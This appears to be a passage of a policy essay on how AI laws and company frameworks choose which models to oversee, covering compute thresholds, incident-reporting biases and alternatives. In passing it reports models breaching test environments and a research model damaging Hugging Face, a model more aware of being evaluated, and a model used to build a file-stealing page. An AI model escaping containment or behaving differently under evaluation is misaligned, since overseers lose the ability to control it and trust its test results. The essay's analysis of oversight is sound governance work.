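But GLM-5.3 can also help attackers. Lambert describes how Epoch AI used it to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited with Firefox. He points out that a criminal would still have to get victims to the page and that finding a flaw is only one step of an attack, but criminals have long experience with the other steps.

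A quiet month is also weak evidence. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that releasing GLM-5.3 would lead to a disaster, and a 50% chance that any such disaster would become visible within a month. After a quiet month, they should lower their estimate of the risk only to about 11%. What happened in October doesn't refute Lambert, because nobody has shown that the attackers used an open-weight model.

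### Why counting incidents can't settle it

All the incidents with a named model involve OpenAI or Anthropic, but people watch frontier companies much more closely, so this may not mean that harmful surprises come mainly from the frontier. Anthropic found its breaches only because it kept the records and searched them. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. If an open-weight model running on a private computer did the same, there might be no records to search.

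Uneven reporting could easily reverse the comparison. Suppose the public learns of half the serious incidents at frontier companies, but only one in twenty of those involving open-weight models. If we knew of ten incidents at the companies and two involving open-weight models, the actual totals would be about 20 and 40.

Frontier models also get more chances to cause incidents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym without their usual safeguards, and many had impossible tasks. Hardly anyone runs small models this way. To compare frontier and small models, researchers would need to know how often each kind runs in similar conditions without incident. Anthropic's count of 141,006 runs is a rare example of such data, but it covers only one company's cybersecurity tests and isn't broken down by model.

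There are also few cases in total. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, notes that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. The first disclosure prompted the second, so they weren't independent.

Public databases often leave out the details needed to compare new and older models. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breaches to "Claude AI models" and misconfigured test environments. Someone counting such summaries would record three cases of misconfiguration and miss that one model stopped while another continued.

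The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved in such incidents, which safeguards were on, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but even a short report would be far more useful for comparing new and old models if it named the exact model version and gave the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong.

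## How rules choose which models to oversee

Regulators can't wait for incidents to learn which models are dangerous, so they have to choose which ones to oversee in advance. They can choose by size, measured capability, novelty or developer. The argument from novelty supports choosing new models, but the main laws use training compute, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue.

### The laws

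The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserve their heaviest duties for large companies.

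| Law | Models or developers covered | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus any the Commission designates | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days | Since January 1, 2026 |
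| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California after amendments | Similar to California's, but with incident reports within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |

In Europe, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that the Commission would weigh seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality of the training data, test results and the number of users.

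This power to designate smaller models is the Act's best answer to the equal-uncertainty objection, but it has two weaknesses. The Commission must discover that a small model is dangerous, even though its developer has no duty to run the tests that would show it. The model must also match the most advanced models in capabilities or impact, so one that is good only at hacking might not qualify.

SB 53 counts the compute that a developer adds through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers some models that a count of pretraining compute alone would miss. It also covers models that companies use internally, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But it does not require particular tests or let the state block a release. It treats losing control of a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a breach like the one at Hugging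 Face might not qualify on that ground.

The thresholds can miss models like GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills worried its developer. Its base model uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so it would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 420 trillion to reach 10²⁶. GLM-5.3 is therefore probably below the American thresholds, unless its fine-tuning took an enormous amount of compute.

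President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked, required reports on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute works well as a filter for biological models, because specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. A threshold low enough to cover the dangerous tools might also cover many laboratories.

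California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had two very different definitions of the models it covered before the governor vetoed it. The May 2024 version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024, so it would have applied to smaller and smaller models as algorithms improved. The final version dropped this and required that training cost at least $100 million, so it would have covered fewer large models as computing became cheaper. Bullock and colleagues say the first definition protects against covering too little and the second against covering too much.

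The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025, before the later amendments, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing used to make them cost more than $5 million. It would have covered some capable small models without a separate test of each, but not models that a developer improved in other ways.

### What companies go by

Companies base their precautions mainly on measured capability. OpenAI applied the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar "critical capability levels". These thresholds are more relevant to danger than a FLOP count because a model of any size can reach them.

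But a company still needs a rule for when to test, and novelty is part of that rule. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, although someone has to notice this first.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 came closer to measuring novelty. It required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. This meant a gain worth a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The policy also required a full assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. This six-month rule incorporated much of the equal-uncertainty objection, because it treated an old model as partly unknown once people had found better ways to use it. Version 3.0 of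 the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, which brings it closer to oversight of the whole company.

Capability thresholds would be harder to use as a legal trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that if a law applied only once a developer had found a dangerous property, developers would have a reason not to look for one. Company frameworks have a milder form of this problem, since the company that runs the tests also bears the consequences of a bad result.

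### A legal test of novelty

Some laws outside AI treat novelty as a reason for scrutiny. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company needs permission to manufacture a new chemical, meaning one that isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of chemicals already made in the country. Regulators know about the listed chemicals, though some may be dangerous.

Bullock and colleagues call this kind of criterion an "epistemic element", because it depends on what regulators know. They suggest a law on AI could include one, so that a model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it. Such a criterion matches the argument from novelty better than any compute threshold does. But it's hard to apply, because a model has no equivalent of a chemical formula that an official could look up. Bullock and colleagues expect that such a law would have to use a proxy for unknown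 capabilities or let a regulator decide case by case.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties in the AI Act, comes closest to this kind of test. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security, and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair. The chapter invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. It also says that scrutiny should be proportionate and that developers needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

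An appendix on "similarly safe or safer" models turns this into a procedure, which a developer applies to one risk at a time, such as biological weapons. The developer first chooses a safe reference model. That model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know it well enough to make a comparison, and must have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

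1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, access or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

The developer of a model that qualifies doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators (Future of Life Institute, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025) or publish summaries of its safety documents (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). It still has to assess the model and report to the EU's AI Office. METR's 2025 template for company frameworks makes the decision a separate step.

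Suppose OpenAI wanted to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, and had already found the older model's biological risk acceptable. In cybersecurity, the newer model would fail the second condition, because OpenAI calls it one of its two most capable releases in that field. In biology it might pass, since Mowshowitz reads its results on some tests as slightly worse than the older model's. But the newer model is also more aware of when it is being evaluated. This known difference in behaviour makes those results less trustworthy, so OpenAI would have trouble meeting the third condition.

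Much depends on how large a difference counts as negligible. Suppose the new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, and the developer runs ten independent benchmarks with some random error in each. The chance that the new model scores no higher on all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the developer ignores differences of up to two standard errors, the chance rises to about 79%, but a model that is better by one standard error on every benchmark would also pass about 18% of the time. A strict reading would therefore deny the lighter treatment to almost every equally capable model, while a loose one would extend it to some more capable models.

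A harder problem arises when the reference model already scores close to the maximum, as Claude Mythos Preview did on most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. A much stronger successor could get nearly the same scores and look no more capable. The benchmarks need to be hard enough that the reference model scores well below the maximum, and developers are least likely to have such benchmarks just after a surprising improvement. The option to use a model from before July 2025 as the reference is also a weakness, because that model may never have had a full assessment.

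Still, the clause corrects the assumption, in premise 5 of the argument from novelty, that the stronger models had proved harmless. Besides requiring that evaluators have seen a more capable model, the Code requires the developer to have good reason to consider that model's risk acceptable. If the reference model is acceptable only because its developer keeps it behind safeguards, an equally capable open-weight model would fail the third condition.

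However, the clause only partly answers the equal-uncertainty objection. It can lighten the duties on a large model that resembles a familiar one, but developers apply it only to models that already have systemic-risk duties, so it can't extend oversight to a small model with a new and dangerous skill.

Two other parts of the Code deal with uncertainty more directly. Developers have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and to state their assumptions and uncertainties. They don't have to forecast each test score. They also have to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they can define by time, training compute, inference compute or who has access. Those tests could reveal gains that come after training, which the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold does not measure.

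### The ratchet

A fixed compute threshold keeps covering models after evaluators understand them well, so the list of covered models grows with each generation. Models comparable to GPT-4 were at the frontier in 2023, and the EU set its threshold low enough to include them. A new model trained with as much compute in 2028 will still be above the threshold, even if thousands of companies have used similar models for years.

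The US government had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many millions of operations they could theoretically perform per second. Bullock and colleagues recount that ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

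Heim and Koessler think regulators should expect to move an AI threshold, but it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. They distinguish three places to put it. A threshold above the largest existing models covers only unprecedented ones, as the US order did when President Biden signed it. A threshold at the frontier also covers the best models already in use, as the EU's does. One below the frontier gives a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models later turn out to be harmless.

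The main reason to raise a threshold is better knowledge of which models are safe. Regulators impose these duties because a model might be dangerous, so the duties should end for model sizes that prove safe. A second reason is that cheaper chips and better algorithms let startups and universities train models above the threshold, so more developers have to comply and more money is spent checking that they do. A third reason is that a society that gets better at defending itself can tolerate more capable models.

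Better algorithms are also the main reason to lower a threshold, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of this improvement as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, since better defences may offset part of its effect. They would also allow for later gains from elicitation, perhaps with a roughly tenfold buffer.

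Cheaper chips let more developers afford a given amount of compute, but they don't make a model trained with that amount more capable. Heim and Koessler therefore suspect a misunderstanding in the AI Act, which directs the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold. A regulator who raises the threshold for that reason reduces the burden on small companies but accepts more risk. The Act also omits two factors they consider crucial: better knowledge of what makes a model risky and changes in how well society can cope with the risks.

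These reasons can conflict even within a single law. Tests might show that models of a certain size are harmless in biology, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Open-weight models of the same size might meanwhile become dangerous at hacking, which is a reason to lower it. A single compute threshold can't be both raised and lowered, which is another reason to use compute only as a first filter.

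Another difficulty is that regulations change slowly. Heim and Koessler want regulators to review a threshold at least every couple of months. In the United States, the usual process for changing a regulation takes several months to several years, according to Bullock and colleagues. At the faster rates of progress considered earlier, the compute needed for a given ability could fall tenfold within a year or so, before a new threshold took effect. Since 2024, US courts have also deferred less to agencies' readings of vague laws, so Bullock and colleagues advise Congress to state explicitly that an agency may update the definition.

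### How many models the thresholds would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the lists will grow. They first projected how much computing the world will use for AI, with growth of about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 30% to 40% of it goes into training released models, and divided that share between large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. After running the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, they obtained these 90% ranges, with medians in brackets:

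| Models counted | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year | 51–119 (77) | 103–306 (165) |
| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year | 12–38 (24) | 45–148 (81) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest training run | 6–29 (15) | 7–35 (15) |

The number of models above each fixed threshold grows faster every year. A threshold that moves with the largest training run to date avoids this. From 2025 to 2028 it would cover between 6 and 35 new models a year, with a median of 14 to 16.

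These forecasts are rough. When Kumar and Manning checked them against the years 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within the predicted range, but they had used those same years to build the forecasts. Their database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or expensive to train, so their medians are probably too low, especially for smaller models. The forecasts also leave out versions that other companies make by fine-tuning. On the other hand, some of the models may never be offered in Europe or the United States.

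The growing number of models above the EU's threshold looks less alarming next to the cost of testing every model. The number rises by 48 between the medians for 2027 and 2028. At the $2 million per test assumed in the toy calculation, testing those 48 would cost about $96 million, compared with $30 million for the 15 models near the frontier and $10 billion for 5,000 models of every size. A regulator could afford to keep the EU's threshold for a few more years if crossing it led only to a test. The growth would be a much bigger problem if each of those models also needed a licence or a month's delay.

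A moving threshold also has a flaw, because it can exempt models that have not become any safer. If one company trained a model with more than ten times as much compute as anyone else's, the rule would no longer cover any other model from that year. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice of threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its position relative to the frontier. In cybersecurity, where several models already have dangerous skills, absolute capability matters more.

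### Other ways to choose

The alternatives to a compute threshold make different mistakes:

| Approach | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5–10% on a risk index | Risky models of any size, if the index is good | Dangerous models outside the top group | Scoring every model |
| Rules for large developers | All models and practices of the biggest spenders, including internal use | Dangerous models from smaller companies | Supervision of a few companies |
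| Combined criteria | Large models, plus others with worrying test results or many users | Small models that nobody has tested | Several measurements to keep up to date |
| Rules on use | Harmful uses by people the law can find, with a model of any size | Criminals, and harm before release | Paperwork for many ordinary businesses |
| Rules for systems and cloud services | Gains from tools and from extra computing at the time of use | Models on private computers | Monitoring, and loss of privacy |

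Hooker proposes auditing the 5 to 10% of models that score highest on an index of several risk measures. This addresses the equal-uncertainty objection, since a small model with a high score would qualify. It also can't cause a ratchet, because the share stays the same. But the number of audits depends on which models are ranked. If developers release 5,000 models a year and all are ranked, 5 to 10% means 250 to 500 audits, far more than the 14 to 16 models a year near the largest training run. If only 100 notable models are ranked, it means 5 to 10 audits, and some dangerous small models may be left out of the ranking.

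Auditing a fixed percentage of models also ignores how dangerous the models are overall. Auditors would examine hundreds of safe models in a year when none were dangerous, and could miss dangerous ones just below the cutoff in a year when many were. Someone also has to score the models before choosing among them. A cheap automated test could do this, but the scores' accuracy would depend on how well the test elicits the models' capabilities.

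Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional essay, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, want the law to cover companies, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They argue that training compute became a worse guide in 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini. This small reasoning model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047.

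Their approach also avoids the question of what counts as a new model, which is hard to answer when developers keep fine-tuning and combining old ones. A company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in its models, and report big decisions in between. The law could also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee. It could have applied in July's breaches to OpenAI's insecure test environment, OpenAI's unreleased research model and Anthropic's older Opus 4.7.

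But rules for large developers address only half of the equal-uncertainty objection. They cover a big company's small and old models but miss equally dangerous ones from a company that spends less. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities could spread to models far behind the frontier, and say they "do not have any very good answer" for that case. They mention strict limits on possessing such models but worry about personal liberty, and are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues add that regulating developers works poorly for open-weight models, and that licensing companies could protect established ones from competition.

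The California Report, by contrast, advises against general thresholds based on company size, because a small company can build a powerful model and a large one may build nothing risky. It considers compute the most attractive measure of a model's cost but prefers to combine it with other measures, such as risk evaluation results and the model's effects after release. SB 53, which followed a few months later, combines compute with revenue.

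How a law combines its criteria matters as much as which ones it includes. Suppose a compute threshold misses 40% of dangerous models, a quick capability test misses 50%, and their mistakes are independent. A law that covers models meeting either criterion misses 20%, while one that requires both misses 70%. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only when both compute and revenue are high, so the revenue criterion can only narrow its reach. The EU covers a model if it exceeds the compute threshold or the Commission designates it. Only an either-or rule like this can cover a small model, and only if someone tests small models.

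Rules on use apply whatever the size or age of the model, so the equal-uncertainty objection doesn't affect them. But they can be very broad. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that influences decisions about jobs, loans, health care and similar matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have had to write an assessment merely because it advertised a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people. Liability might reach the developer, since Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat high training compute as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

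Goemans and colleagues would put some duties on companies that build systems around other people's models. A coding assistant with good tools may be far more capable than the model inside it, and the company that built the assistant is best placed to test it. These duties would address the gains from elicitation that make it so uncertain what small models can do. But most such products add no dangerous ability, and regulators would have trouble finding the few that do.

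Cloud companies could check who their customers are, look for signs of misuse, or watch for unusually heavy computing. The last method would probably miss small models. A model with 4 billion parameters that answers a question 160 times uses roughly as much computing as a model with 640 billion parameters that gives one answer of the same length. That amount would hardly stand out in a data centre. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that monitoring customers' content on a large scale would be legal or commercially practical.

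*Beyond Training* is more optimistic about the technology. It rates twenty ways to monitor or control models while people use them and finds that the technical basis for fifteen already exists commercially. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. None of the twenty would be adequate against a capable government running its own models, and they largely cannot reach people who run a model on their own computers.

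The best answer to the equal-uncertainty objection is therefore to combine a cheap test of some small models, which would find the ones that need a closer look, with a power like the Commission's, which would let a regulator impose duties on them. No current law fully provides both. The Commission can designate models, but the Act doesn't require anyone to regularly test a sample of those below 10²⁵ FLOP.
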